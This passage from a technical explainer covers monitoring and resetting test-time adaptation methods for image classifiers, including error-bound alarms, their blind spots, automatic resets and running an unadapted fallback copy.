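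In the traffic example with 90% lorries, suppose the head gives the correct probabilities for the source data, and a prediction counts as uncertain if its probability is below 0.9. On the source, 6.8% of predictions are uncertain, including 5.1% that are uncertain but right. After recentring, 34.9% are uncertain, so the lower bound on the error is 34.9% − 5.1% = 29.8%, and the true error is 31.0%. Matching the variance as well stretches the scores, which makes the model more confident without correcting any predictions, so the bound drops to about 20%.

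Schirmer and colleagues use 1,000 labelled source examples and recalibrate the threshold as the model adapts, because methods such as Tent reduce uncertainty over time. Their monitor raises an alarm when the estimated error, after allowing for sampling error, exceeds the source error by more than a chosen tolerance. If its assumptions hold, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit (20% in their experiments).

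For all the adaptation methods tested, the monitor raised no alarm on unshifted ImageNet and raised one within 25 batches under the most severe Gaussian noise. It also detected a deliberately induced collapse, in which Tent with a very high learning rate assigned every picture to one class. But it failed under severe shift for two methods that change only the last layer, because uncertainty varied too little between pictures at the start, which made the bound too loose. Replacing uncertainty with the distance from a feature to the nearest class prototype gave a tighter bound.

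That failure could also occur in PCA methods that correct the last feature or the class prototypes, though Schirmer and colleagues did not test any. An entropy search like ELaTTA's is a particular concern because it selects for confident predictions, which could look safe even when they are wrong. A monitor based on the unadapted model's confidence would avoid that bias, but it would measure how hard the inputs are rather than whether the correction worked.

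The monitor also averages the error over the whole stream, which makes it slow to detect a late failure. Suppose the error is 5% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%. The running average takes another 125 batches to reach 10%, and allowing for sampling error adds to the delay. Restarting the average at regular intervals shortens the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

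Another approach, in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023), estimates accuracy from how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled inputs. It assumes that agreement and accuracy follow the same linear trend between source and target. Models that share a mistake also agree, so neither approach would detect the 180° turn from the earlier example.

### Resetting and switching off

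The right response to an alarm depends on whether the harm comes from accumulated state. SSA carries forward its normalization weights, TACT carries forward its averaged prototypes, and online ELaTTA carries forward its 16 coefficients. Restoring the original values removes any accumulated errors. Harm from changed class proportions would return with the next batch after a reset, because the method would calculate the same wrong correction again. In that case, the operator should switch the correction off or blend in more of the source statistics.

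*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* describes two methods that reset automatically. SAR restores the model when its loss collapses, and CoTTA returns a random selection of parameters to their source values at every step. Resetting too often can discard useful adaptation. In the same study's stream of 256 batches, Tent was two points more accurate on Gaussian noise the second time it appeared, after 160 batches of other corruptions.

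None of the methods collapsed in that stream, but a traffic camera on a busy road would process 256 batches of 64 vehicles within days. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, most evaluations cover at most tens of shifts, while a system in long-term use may encounter hundreds or thousands.

The operator can run an unadapted copy alongside the adapted model for comparison and as a fallback. This takes little extra compute for ELaTTA and TALOR, which need only one more pass through the head. SSA needs a second pass through the whole network, so the operator might run the copy on only one batch in ten. If the two models' predictions suddenly disagree more often, or the gap between their predicted class proportions grows, the operator has a good reason to label a few pictures from that batch.
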